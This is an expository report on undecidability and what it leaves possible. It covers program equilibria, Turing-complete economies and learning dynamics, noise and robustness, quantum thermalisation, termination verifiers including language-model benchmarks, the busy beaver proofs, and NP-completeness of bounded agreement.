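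The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* argues that an agent cannot reliably find out from another agent's code how the other makes decisions, even if the two are clones, because Rice's theorem makes all such properties undecidable. Commenters reply that the theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. They point to languages such as Coq (now called Rocq), in which every program that passes an automatic check is certain to halt.

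The easiest case is two identical programs. Suppose two people each submit a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's text. One possible program cooperates if the other text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Comparing two texts is easy, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it. If both people submit this program, the two copies cooperate and each person gets 3. If one person switches to a different program, the other's program defects and the person who switched gets at most 1, so submitting the two copies is a Nash equilibrium.

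This program is so strict that it defects even against a copy of itself with one extra comment. By Rice's theorem, it cannot be changed to recognise every program that behaves as it does. But it could be changed to cooperate with any program that comes with a checkable proof of equivalent behaviour, which would give people who want cooperation a reason to supply such a proof.

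## Whether a system ever reaches equilibrium

A system can have a known equilibrium and never settle there. A frictionless pendulum has a resting position at the bottom of its swing, but once moving, it keeps passing that point without stopping. The reachability problem is to determine whether a system that starts in a given state ever reaches another state, or any of a set of states. A formula solves this problem for the pendulum, but some other systems with simple rules can run any program, and for these no algorithm can give the answer in every case.

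### An economy that simulates a computer

*Undecidability in Macroeconomics* (Chandra and Chandra, 1993) describes such an economy. It has finitely many agents, each representing one internal state of a Turing machine. A shock, such as a subsidy, moves from agent to agent because an agent that has just sold some goods buys more from a neighbour, who then does the same. The agent the shock has reached represents the machine's current state, and the quantities of two goods that agent has sold represent the tape.

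Suppose that the tape contains only the symbols 0 and 1. Let g₀ be the symbol the machine is reading, g₁, g₂, … the symbols to its left, and h₀, h₁, … the symbols to its right. The two quantities are

a = g₀/3 + g₁/9 + g₂/27 + …

b = h₀/3 + h₁/9 + h₂/27 + …

For example, let the tape be 1 0 **1** 1, where the machine is reading the symbol in bold and all other squares hold 0. Then a = 1/3 + 0/9 + 1/27 = 10/27, and b = 1/3.

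If the machine's rule is to write 1 and move left, the tape becomes 1 **0** 1 1. Multiplying a by 3 and subtracting 1 removes the first symbol and moves the others up one place. Adding 1 to b and dividing by 3 puts a new 1 in front:

- The new a is 3 × 10/27 − 1 = 1/9.
- The new b is (1 + 1/3)/3 = 4/9.

These are the right values for the new tape, since 0/3 + 1/9 = 1/9 and 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9.

The agent performs this arithmetic by maximising its utility. It started with one unit of each good and has sold a = 10/27 of the first and b = 1/3 of the second. Consuming x units of the first good gives it utility 2√(2a) × √x, and for each unit it buys it gives up one unit of leisure, which is worth 1. It therefore buys until one more unit would add exactly 1 to its utility, which happens at x = 2a = 20/27. It still has 17/27, so it buys 1/9. It has similar preferences for the second good, of which it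 wants (4 − 2b)/3 = 10/9. It has 2/3 left, so it buys 4/9. The neighbour who sells it these amounts is the next agent to receive the shock.

The agent's choice of neighbour depends on the symbol the machine is reading. If the symbol is 1, *a* is at least 1/3. If it is 0, *a* is at most 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/6. The agent's preferences differ between these two ranges, so it buys a different pair of goods, from a different neighbour, for each symbol. Base 3 leaves a gap between the ranges, which would meet at 1/2 in base 2.

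Let H be the agent that stands for the halting state. The shock reaches H exactly when the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide, for every economy of this kind and every shock, whether the shock reaches a given agent. Since one universal machine can run every program, this is true even of a single fixed economy in which only the initial shock varies. The question is semi-decidable, because one can follow the shock from agent to agent. If H also buys nothing, the economy comes to rest exactly when the shock reaches H, so whether it comes to rest is undecidable even though the resting state is obvious.

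Chandra and Chandra acknowledge that the result does not apply to the models macroeconomists usually publish. They add that some problems remain decidable, including some with identical agents, convergent sequences or a finite time horizon. The preferences in their economy are also artificial, since the value an agent places on a good depends on exactly how much the agent has just sold.

They argue that the result casts doubt on the rational expectations hypothesis, which says that people's forecasts make the best use of the information they have. The result does show that a forecaster with complete information could be unable to predict where a shock will go. But no agent in this economy needs such a forecast, because each only has to solve a small problem about its own purchases.

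### Learning in games

Economists often defend the Nash equilibrium by arguing that players who keep adjusting their strategies will get there eventually. One standard model of adjustment is replicator dynamics. If xᵢ is the probability with which a player chooses action i, then at every moment

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (payoff of action i − average payoff)

Actions that do better than average therefore become more common. This is a no-regret method, meaning that in the long run a player's average payoff is at least as high as any single action would have given against the same opponents.

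In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose both start with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and follow replicator dynamics. The average payoff is always zero, and the payoffs of the three moves add up to zero, so the product of the three probabilities never changes. That product starts at 1/32 but would be 1/27 at the equilibrium, so the players circle the equilibrium forever without reaching it.

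A constant product settles the question for this game, but no method can settle such questions for all games. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, prove that replicator dynamics in a two-player game can simulate any Turing machine. Their proof has three steps:

1. They start from a result by other researchers, who had found polynomial equations that simulate a universal machine through the motion of a point on a 17-dimensional sphere.
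2. They extend the motion to the surrounding space so that it approaches the sphere, and shift everything so that all coordinates are positive.
3. The equations then have the form of a population model, in which each species' growth rate depends on the sizes of all the populations. An earlier theorem translates every such model exactly into replicator dynamics for some game.

The proof shows that a game with at most about 10¹⁷ actions is enough, and the minimum is probably much lower. A program and its input determine the players' starting strategies, and each possible output corresponds to a region of strategies. Play enters that region exactly when the program halts with that output. So no algorithm can decide, for all starting strategies and every region, whether play ever enters the region.

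Andrade and colleagues conclude that it is also undecidable whether learning converges to an equilibrium, because they regard this as a special case of reachability. That doesn't follow, since a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable. The regions in their proof represent program outputs and need not contain an equilibrium. Andrade and colleagues note that the undecidability may not hold for specific games or learning methods.

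Computers update strategies in separate steps, often using multiplicative weights, a discrete version of replicator dynamics. The known bound on the difference between the two grows exponentially with the number of steps. Andrade and colleagues show that, with small enough steps, multiplicative weights can simulate a machine for any fixed length of time. They leave open whether it can simulate every machine without a time limit.

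### A game with no convergent dynamic

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that in some games no adjustment rule of a certain kind converges to the Nash equilibria. Their example has three actions for each player. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Column: 1 | Column: 2 | Column: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: 1 | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
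| Row: 2 | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Row: 3 | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. With Row's action first, they are (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3), (2, 2), (3, 2) and (3, 1). Moving from each cell to the next, and from the last back to the first, changes only one player's action and leaves that player's payoff the same. For example, if Row plays 1, Column gets 1 from either action 1 or action 3. At each step, every mixture of the player's two actions also gives an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

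The theorem covers rules that are continuous and deterministic and that don't move players who are already at an equilibrium. It defines convergence by a continuous measure of distance from equilibrium. This measure must fall whenever the players are not at an equilibrium, and it must have the same value at all equilibria that are connected to each other.

The published proof uses Conley index theory, a branch of topology, but a picture conveys the idea. If such a rule existed, it could be applied to every point of a sheet of strategies stretched across the loop like the skin of a drum. The sheet's edge would stay still because it consists of equilibria. All other points would move closer to the loop, and after enough time the whole sheet would lie inside a thin tube around it. The sheet would have to tear to fit there, because a sheet inside the tube cannot span the hole in the middle. A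 continuous motion cannot tear the sheet, so no such rule exists.

This result concerns a single small game whose equilibria are easy to list, and it excludes adjustment rules whether or not a program can compute them, so it is not an undecidability result. A device that solved the halting problem could determine whether a shock reaches agent H in the economy of Chandra and Chandra, but it would not get around this result.

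The conclusion depends heavily on the definition of convergence. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that players could choose one equilibrium and move straight towards it. This rule reaches an equilibrium from every starting point in every game. It fails the 2023 definition in the example only because some paths lead away from one part of the loop towards another. Almost all games have isolated equilibria, and in those games the rule can satisfy the whole definition.

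Players who follow this rule need to know an equilibrium in advance. Biggar and colleagues show that, in two-player games, one can quickly find any equilibrium that lies on a given line. If the players could quickly compute which direction to move, that direction would give such a line, and they would have a fast algorithm for finding equilibria, which computer scientists doubt exists. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every convergent rule whose steps are all easy to compute would imply a similarly unlikely result. This is hard to prove because such a rule might still need exponentially many steps.

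Milionis and colleagues extend the theorem to approximate equilibria, and to all games whose payoffs are close enough to those in the table, but they assume that the players stay put at every approximate equilibrium. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the argument works for tolerances up to about 0.09, according to *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper.

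Rules that involve chance can lead players to equilibrium. Players who keep jumping to random strategies eventually come close to one, although this can take exponentially long. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) studies a more realistic rule, in which players switch to their best reply but sometimes keep their current strategy. When there are many players and each has few actions, this rule leads to an equilibrium in which no player randomises, in nearly all games that have one.

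### Noise and limited precision

The economy of Chandra and Chandra stores a whole tape in two quantities of goods. If the goods were loaves of bread, the sixtieth symbol would correspond to less than one atom. Each move to the left also triples any error in a. After eleven such moves in a row, an error of one millionth has grown larger than the gap between 1/6 and 1/3, and the agent may mistake a 0 for a 1.

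Asarin and Bouajjani (2001), in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems*, show that noise only partly removes undecidability, although many researchers suspected that it would remove it completely. In one of their models, noise can change any symbol on a Turing machine's tape that is more than n squares from the head. A larger n means less noise, just as a more distant symbol corresponds to a smaller quantity of goods in the economy.

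For any fixed n, a program can decide whether the noisy machine could halt, because only the 2n + 1 squares around the head matter and they have finitely many possible contents. If halting is impossible at some noise level, a program that tries n = 1, 2, 3 and so on will eventually find such a level. It can therefore confirm every "no" to the question of whether the machine could halt at every noise level, however low. For the ordinary halting problem, a program can confirm every "yes" instead.

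A system is robust if arbitrarily small noise doesn't change which states it can reach. Reachability is decidable for robust systems because the answer is the same with and without noise, so running both searches in alternating steps will find it.

Adding noise does not make every system robust. Any machine M that uses more and more tape if it runs forever can be changed to succeed only if it finds the symbol #, which only noise can put on the tape. If M halts, it uses only part of the tape, and noise beyond that part has no effect. If M runs forever, its head eventually reaches squares where noise may have written #, however low the noise level. The changed machine can therefore succeed at every noise level exactly when M never halts, and whether M halts is undecidable.

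This construction also shows that no algorithm can recognise all robust systems. Without noise, the changed machine never succeeds, so noise makes a difference exactly when M runs forever. Anyone using the decidability result therefore has to establish by other means that the system is robust.

*Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) extends the result to systems that change continuously and to hybrid systems, such as a heater with a thermostat, which combine continuous change with sudden switches. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) describes a formal logic in which every true robust reachability property of a hybrid system has a proof, even if the system may run for an unlimited time. But decidability depends on how noise is defined. Asarin and Bouajjani note that Thomas Henzinger found reachability remained undecidable when he allowed small changes to a system's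 path instead of its rules.

Even when the problem is decidable, it can be very hard. In *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, Blanc (2026) studies systems in which the harmless level of noise does not shrink too fast as the descriptions of the states get longer. Under some further conditions, reachability for these systems is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The known methods for such problems can take exponential time.

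Asarin and Bouajjani consider every effect that noise could have, however unlikely. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, instead add a small random error at every step and study the system's long-run statistics, such as the fraction of time it spends in each region. They compare these statistics to long-range weather forecasts. Forecasters may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday, but they can give a good estimate of the range of temperatures on a date next year.

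Without noise, even such long-run statistics can be uncomputable. Braverman and colleagues prove that they become computable for almost every noise level, provided the system's rule is computable and its states stay within a bounded region. If the noise follows a bell curve and the rule is simple enough, computing the statistics to a precision finer than the noise level takes little extra computation. Noise therefore makes the system's long-run behaviour easier to predict, even though it makes the next states harder to predict.

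A noisy system can still compute, but only with limited memory. In the economy, errors of about one millionth in a and b would leave roughly 10¹² distinguishable pairs of quantities, or about 40 bits of memory. The memory of the systems that Braverman and colleagues study grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the size of the noise. They conjecture that noise removes uncomputable behaviour from every system with finitely many dimensions. An ordinary computer with unlimited storage could run any program despite noise, but it would have infinitely many dimensions, so the conjecture does not cover it.

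The results about statistics do not directly answer the original question. If random errors can be of any size, as with a bell curve, the system will almost certainly visit every region eventually. The question of whether the shock ever reaches H is then trivial, and the useful questions are how soon and how often it does.

### Thermal equilibrium

A system of many quantum particles usually relaxes to thermal equilibrium, or thermalises, but some systems never do. In *Undecidability in quantum thermalization*, Shiraishi and Matsumoto (2021) prove that no algorithm can determine from the forces between the particles whether a system will thermalise.

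The system is a ring of particles in which each interacts only with its neighbours, always in the same way. Some of the particles act as the tape of a universal machine, and most of the others only store a value that contributes to a measured average. If the machine halts, a second machine travels around the ring and flips these values; otherwise they stay as they were. The long-run average therefore shows whether the universal machine halts.

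The average does not need to be measured exactly, because the two cases differ widely. But the construction relies on other idealisations. The program is encoded in the digits of a proportion that depends on the forces between the particles, so longer programs require more precisely set forces. The proof also concerns the limit of an infinitely large ring, since there is no limit to how much tape a program may need before it halts.

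Whether a finite system reaches equilibrium is decidable. Devulapalli, Mooney and Watson (2025), in *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems*, prove that determining whether a measured quantity settles near a given value is PSPACE-complete, so even a quantum computer is unlikely to solve this problem efficiently in every case.

Physicists can still prove that most starting states of many systems thermalise. In *Quantum thermalization must occur in translation-invariant systems at high temperature*, Pilatowsky-Cameo and Choi (2025) prove this for two-state particles on a regular grid. They assume that the interactions are local and the same everywhere, that the temperature is high enough, and that no two differences between energy levels coincide exactly. Under these conditions, a typical state from a large class of easily prepared states comes to look thermal in every small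 part of the system. The theorem is about typical states, so it does not determine whether any particular state will thermalise.

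## What an undecidability proof leaves possible

No algorithm can determine for every system, from the forces between its particles, whether it will thermalise. Yet physicists have proved that most starting states of many systems do. These results are compatible because an undecidability proof rules out only a program that always finishes with the right answer for every case in an infinite class. It leaves possible a proof about one case, a program for part of the class, or a program that sometimes outputs "unknown".

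### Single cases

For any single yes-or-no question, either the program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" gives the right answer. A single case is therefore never undecidable in the sense of this report. People may not know which program is right, but a proof can show which one is.

The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where the zeta function equals zero, is a recent example. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 744-state Turing machine that halts if and only if the hypothesis is false. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis together with the company's model Claude, so the machine runs forever. The proof has 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and it has passed several independent checks, according to *AI Just Cracked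 the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

A finite collection of cases is also decidable, because a program can store the right answers in a table, but someone still has to find them. Araújo, Hůla and colleagues did this in *Proving at Scale for Universal Algebra* for a question about finite algebras, which are finite sets with a table for combining their elements. The question is whether some finite list of equations that hold in the algebra implies all the others. For the numbers 0 and 1 with addition modulo 2, the usual axioms for groups and the equation x + x = 0 are enough.

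Ralph McKenzie proved in 1996 that no algorithm can decide, for every finite algebra, whether all the equations true in it follow from a finite list of them. Nobody knows whether there is an algorithm for finite semigroups, the finite algebras with one associative operation. But AI agents under human direction settled the question for all 17,282 semigroups with up to six elements, and Lean checked the proofs. Only four of these semigroups have no such list.

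### Cases that a proof system cannot settle

Suppose an algorithm can list a system's axioms, and the system proves only true statements about programs. A program can then search through all the system's proofs. If the system could prove non-halting for every program that never halts, this search would confirm every case of non-halting, which no program can do. So some program runs forever although the system cannot prove that it does. This is a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Programs that halt are never among the unprovable cases, because the record of a halting run proves that the program halts.

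Examples come from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency if it includes enough arithmetic. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard system of axioms for set theory, and halts if it finds one. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF cannot prove this. The construction used to prove the agreement problem undecidable can turn this machine into a market. If ZF is consistent, the market has no equilibrium, and ZF cannot prove that either.

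Smaller machines can have the same property. The September 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR*, lists a 256-state machine that someone reported finding with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. A formal check was still in progress.

A case that one system cannot settle may be settled in another. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), someone used GPT-6 Astra in November 2026 to find a 192-state machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, an alternative set theory, is inconsistent. New Foundations cannot prove that this machine runs forever. But Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw have proved from other axioms that New Foundations is consistent, so the machine does run forever. Gödel's theorems limit each fixed system, but they don't identify any case that no acceptable system could settle.

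### Finite systems

If a system has finitely many states, one can list all the states it can reach. Consider a junction with two traffic lights, each red, amber or green, and a timer that counts from 0 to 59. This system has 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 possible states. To check that the lights are never both green, one can start a list with the initial state and keep adding every state that can follow one already on the list. The list stops growing after at most 539 additions, and the lights are never both green if no state on the finished list has two green lights.

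A real computer has finite memory, so in principle this method also determines whether its programs halt. But every extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, and 300 bits have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The method also covers only what the description of the system includes. If the description of the junction leaves out a lamp getting stuck on green, the check will not detect that danger.

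### Verifiers that are sound but incomplete

When a question is semi-decidable, a long enough search will confirm the answer if it is "yes". Software testers use this when they look for crashes, since one input that crashes a program proves it can crash. A search that has found nothing so far doesn't prove that the answer is "no". Blanchard and colleagues describe a five-state Turing machine, Skelet #1, that behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters an endless loop. At a billion steps per second, a simulation would need more than 10³⁵ years to reach the loop.

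A verifier can still prove that many programs never halt. Suppose a program starts with n = 0, adds 4 to n at every step, and halts if n is ever 6. A verifier that tracks only whether n is even or odd has to output "unknown", because n is always even and so is 6. A verifier that tracks the remainder when n is divided by 4 can certify that the program never halts, because the remainder is always 0 and the remainder for 6 is 2.

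Both verifiers replace the set of states the program reaches with a larger set that is easier to describe. If this larger set contains the starting state and no halting state, and no step leads out of it, the program never halts. The method, called abstract interpretation, is sound because the larger set includes every state the program reaches. It is incomplete because the larger set may also contain halting states the program never reaches, such as n = 6 in the set of even numbers.

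Every sound halting verifier that always finishes must output "unknown" on some programs. Let T be such a verifier, and let C be its contrary program from the halting proof, modified to also loop forever if T outputs "unknown". When C runs on its own text, either definite output from T would be wrong, so T must output "unknown", and C runs forever. Anyone who knows that T is sound can work this out and add C to the cases that T certifies, but the improved verifier has a contrary program too.

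A verifier that always outputs "unknown" is sound, so a useful verifier must also certify a large share of the programs that people want to check.

### When an algorithm has to output "I don't know"

The consistent reasoning paradox, a group of theorems from 2024, is about this kind of abstention in optimisation problems. The algorithms in these theorems receive each number in a problem as a program that approximates it.

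Suppose that one euro buys 1 kilogram of flour at shop A and 1 + a kilograms at shop B. A buyer wants exactly 1 kilogram for as little money as possible. The buyer should buy all of it at B if a is positive and all of it at A if a is negative. If a = 0, any split between the shops is equally good. As with the nearly flat supply curve, any algorithm meant to output a split for every a will fail on some program that computes a.

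For infinitely many families of optimisation problems, the theorems establish the following:

- Every algorithm fails on infinitely many descriptions of problems, either by giving a solution that is off by more than 1/10 or by never finishing. If each problem had only one permitted description, some algorithm could solve them all. The failures arise because many programs describe the same number, and a consistent reasoner should treat them alike.
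- No checker that always finishes can detect every wrong solution, even if it has access to a correct one. A checker that tosses coins cannot be right with a probability above 1/2 in every case.
- An algorithm with a time limit can avoid all wrong solutions by outputting "I don't know" when time runs out. With a higher limit it solves more problems, and it eventually solves every problem that has only one solution.
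- No algorithm can solve all the problems that have one solution and output "I don't know" on exactly the others, unless it has such an adjustable limit.

In the flour example, an algorithm with limit n computes a to within 2⁻ⁿ. It names a shop if that makes the sign of a clear, and outputs "I don't know" otherwise. It is never wrong, and a high enough limit lets it name a shop unless a = 0. Even without a limit, no algorithm can output "I don't know" exactly when a = 0, because it would have to decide whether a computable number is zero, which is impossible.

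In the theorems, "AI" means any algorithm, so the results don't depend on how language models work. The theorems measure error by the distance from a correct solution, but an answer far from a correct solution may be almost as good, as in the market with the flat stretch.

### Restricted programming languages

Programmers can avoid the halting problem by using a language in which every program halts. One way to guarantee this is to allow only loops whose number of rounds is known before the loop starts, such as "repeat x times".

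No language of this kind can express every total computable function. Suppose its programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The function that runs program n on input n and adds 1 to the output is total and computable. But if program k computed this function, program k's output on input k would be one more than itself. So the language cannot express this function or an interpreter for its own programs.

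The agreement problem is still undecidable for such a language, because a loop that repeats x times is enough to write the step-counting function f from the proof. So even if a market's supply and demand programs are written in such a language, no algorithm can always decide whether the market has an equilibrium. To make that question decidable, one has to restrict the language much further, for example to formulas like 120 − 4p and 2p.

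### Language models on termination tasks

Programmers usually write a loop with some reason in mind why it will end, and a verifier can often find that reason. SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools, tests this on programs in the language C. The task is to determine whether a program halts on all inputs. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, gave the 2,328 termination tasks from the 2025 competition to five language models. They used the competition's scoring:

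| Output | Points |
|---|---|
| "Always halts", correct | 2 |
| "Can run forever", correct, with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Can run forever", correct, without a valid proof | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Can run forever", wrong | −16 |
| "Always halts", wrong | −32 |

The final score gives equal weight to four categories of programs, and the highest possible score is 4,079. The penalties for wrong outputs are large enough to discourage guessing. For example, "always halts" earns 2 points if it is right and loses 32 if it is wrong, so it raises the score on average only if its probability of being right is above 16/17, or about 94%.

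Sultan and colleagues therefore scored the models in two ways. One used a single output for each program. The other took ten outputs and counted the result as "unknown" unless all the definite verdicts agreed.

| Model | Single output | Ten outputs that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 |

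The best specialised tools in the competition were PROTON with 3,685 points, UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219. With ten outputs, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked behind only PROTON. The weaker models gained most from the voting because it made them abstain more often. Qwen3-32B abstained on 23% of the programs under this rule, compared with 3% for GPT-5. The comparison with the tools does not account for differences in computing resources, since the tools had 15 minutes of CPU time per program and the models ran on other hardware.

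The models were much worse at proving that a program can run forever. For such a proof, a model had to produce a graph of the program's states that contained an endless cycle, and UAutomizer then checked whether the program could follow it. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct verdicts that a program can run forever, and 40.7% of Claude's, came with a valid proof. Most of the failed graphs had the right format but described a path that UAutomizer did not accept. The competition accepts a proof if any of several checkers does, so these figures may be somewhat low.

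Part of the difficulty is the graph format. Sultan and colleagues also asked for the exact condition on the inputs under which a program runs forever. For a loop that adds 2 to x as long as x is even, the condition is that x starts out even. On 40 short programs, Claude's first attempt at the condition was right 87% of the time, while its first graph was valid 80% of the time. On 40 programs whose conditions involved products or squares, Claude found the right condition for 77%.

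These scores don't conflict with the undecidability of the halting problem, because the test has only finitely many programs. They also don't make a language model a sound verifier. The competition requires no proof for "always halts", so a user has to trust the model when it gives that answer. Scores fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5 failed on about 15% of one large group of multithreaded programs.

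A proof checker can remove the need to trust a language model's answers. *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification* describes LIFT, a system that prompts a language model for an upper limit on the number of times a loop can run. If x starts as a positive integer and a loop subtracts 3 from it as long as it is positive, the starting value of x is such a limit. A sound checker then tests the limit, and if the test fails, the model gets feedback and tries again. A bad guess can therefore waste time, but it cannot lead LIFT to certify a program that runs forever. LIFT proved that 152 of 171 benchmark programs halt, more than any other tool in the comparison.

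In *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs*, Medley and Manolios (2026) combined two language models with the theorem prover ACL2. The combination solved 39% more problems than the better model alone and more than three times as many as ACL2's built-in analysis.

### Sorting every five-state machine

The search for the fifth busy beaver value tested verifiers on every five-state machine, including ones that no programmer would write. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the maximum requires showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. Blanchard and colleagues, members of the busy beaver challenge, describe how the project did this.

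The table of a five-state machine has ten entries, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each entry contains one of 20 instructions or is empty, and the machine halts when it reaches an empty entry. There are therefore 21¹⁰ possible tables, or about 16.7 trillion.

To reduce this number, the project started with an empty table and filled in an entry only when the machine reached it, making a copy of the machine for each instruction that could go there. If a machine runs forever without reaching its remaining empty entries, one proof of this covers every way of filling them. For example, suppose the first instruction is to write 0, move right and stay in the same state. The machine then moves right forever, whatever the other nine entries contain, and this settles 21⁹ tables at once. The project also treated machines that differ only in the names of their states as the same. This left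 181,385,789 machines.

The project then applied a series of programs called deciders. Each one always finishes and outputs "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", and a machine with the result "unknown" goes on to the next method. In simplified form, the results were:

| Method | Machines settled |
|---|---|
| Short runs and a search for loops | 175,373,810 |
| Closed sets based on short strings of symbols | 6,005,142 |
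| Closed sets based on repeated words | 6,577 |
| Closed sets supplied in advance | 40 |
| Longer runs, up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |
| Translation into a machine already settled | 24 |

The first method settled 96.7% of the machines by recognising those that return to an earlier configuration and those that repeat the same moves further and further along the tape. The closed sets are a form of abstract interpretation, like the set of multiples of 4 in the earlier example. For 40 machines, the proof already contained a suitable set, so the computer only had to check it.

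Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, including Skelet #1 and Skelet #17. The proof for Skelet #17 is almost 7,000 lines long. A verifier that handled all but these 13 would be excellent for most purposes, but it could not have established the busy beaver value, because any of those machines might have halted after more than 47,176,870 steps.

The complete proof runs inside the proof checker Rocq in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. A reader who trusts Rocq needs to check only a 121-line file containing the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

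### The six-state case

For six states, the same way of filling in tables leaves about 33 billion machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 unsolved machines as of 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. An earlier version, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* (2026), listed 1,314 for January. In September, the number fell from 964 to 797, and the newsletter attributes much of this progress to AI.

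The remaining machines include some that researchers call Cryptids, because their halting depends on a mathematical problem that seems very hard. The best known is Antihydra. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly applies the following rule:

- If x is even, replace it with 3x/2.
- If x is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2.

The sequence begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303. The machine halts if and only if the terms so far ever include more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Of these first ten terms, seven are even and three are odd.

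If odd and even numbers appear in Antihydra's sequence like heads and tails in coin tosses, the machine will almost certainly never halt. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the probability that it halts at about 5 × 10⁻²²⁴³⁹⁴³⁹⁵, based on how far the sequence has already run. But the sequence is not random, and nobody has proved that it behaves as if it were. Some probabilistic models have been wrong about other machines, predicting that they will halt when people have proved that they never do.

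The rule resembles the one in the Collatz problem, which asks whether a sequence reaches 1 from every positive starting number. John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can settle all problems of a general type that includes the Collatz problem. His theorem does not imply that Antihydra's behavior is unprovable, because Antihydra is a single case.

In *At the Limits of Computability*, Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used the company's Gemini models to look for more machines of this type. In their system, a program simulates a machine and looks for patterns on its tape. A language model then guesses rules that summarise many steps at once and drafts a proof, which an AI agent translates into Lean. The system found such rules for eleven six-state machines that had no published analysis, and proved that the rules describe the machines exactly. Each machine now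 has an equivalent problem in arithmetic, but it is still unknown whether any of them halts.

People have also proved individual values of functions that are even harder to compute in general. The beeping busy beaver function gives the longest time a machine with a given number of states can run before it permanently stops using one of them. No algorithm can compute this function for every number of states, even with a device that answers all halting questions. Yet the August issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) reports that a contributor, using Claude, proved that its value for four states is 32,779,478.

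In June 2025, a contributor called mxdys found a machine whose running time is a lower bound on the sixth busy beaver value. A tower of twos is a number such as 2^(2^(2^2)), which has four twos and equals 65,536. The machine runs for more steps than a tower in which the number of twos is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the sixth value. The mathematician Allen Brady made the same prediction about the fifth in 1990.

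## The cost of the finite versions

A price cap makes the whole-number market decidable, but the work of comparing supply and demand at every price grows with the cap. There are 2ⁿ different prices with n binary digits (bits). For n = 20, that is 1,048,576 prices, and a computer that checks a billion prices per second finishes in about a thousandth of a second. For n = 300, it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ prices, and the same computer would need more than 10⁷³ years.

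Computability theory treats these two markets alike, but complexity theory separates them because it studies how the time or memory a problem requires grows with the length of its description. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that this growth matters in practice and also bears on philosophical questions, including the nature of economic rationality.

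### Agreement on n-bit inputs

A program can run for a very long time even on a short input, so the standard bounded problem uses circuits for f and g. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns n input bits into output bits in a single pass. The problem is to decide whether two given circuits have the same output on some n-bit input.

Complexity theorists usually count an algorithm as fast if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence that a fast algorithm can check. Bounded agreement is in NP because an input on which the circuits agree is such evidence.

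A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP has a fast reduction to it. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a formula such as

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or not x₂ or not x₃)

Each bracket is a clause, and all clauses must hold at once. In this example, each clause rules out one of the eight possible settings, which leaves five solutions.

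To translate 3-SAT into bounded agreement, let f(x) be 1 if the bits of x satisfy the formula and 0 otherwise, and let g(x) always be 1. The circuit for f is about as long as the formula, and the two functions agree somewhere exactly when the formula has a solution. Bounded agreement is therefore NP-complete. This is the construction used to prove the unbounded problem undecidable, with a formula in place of the program M. Deciding whether a circuit has a fixed point is NP-complete too, since we can let h(x) be x if x satisfies the formula, and x with its last bit flipped otherwise.

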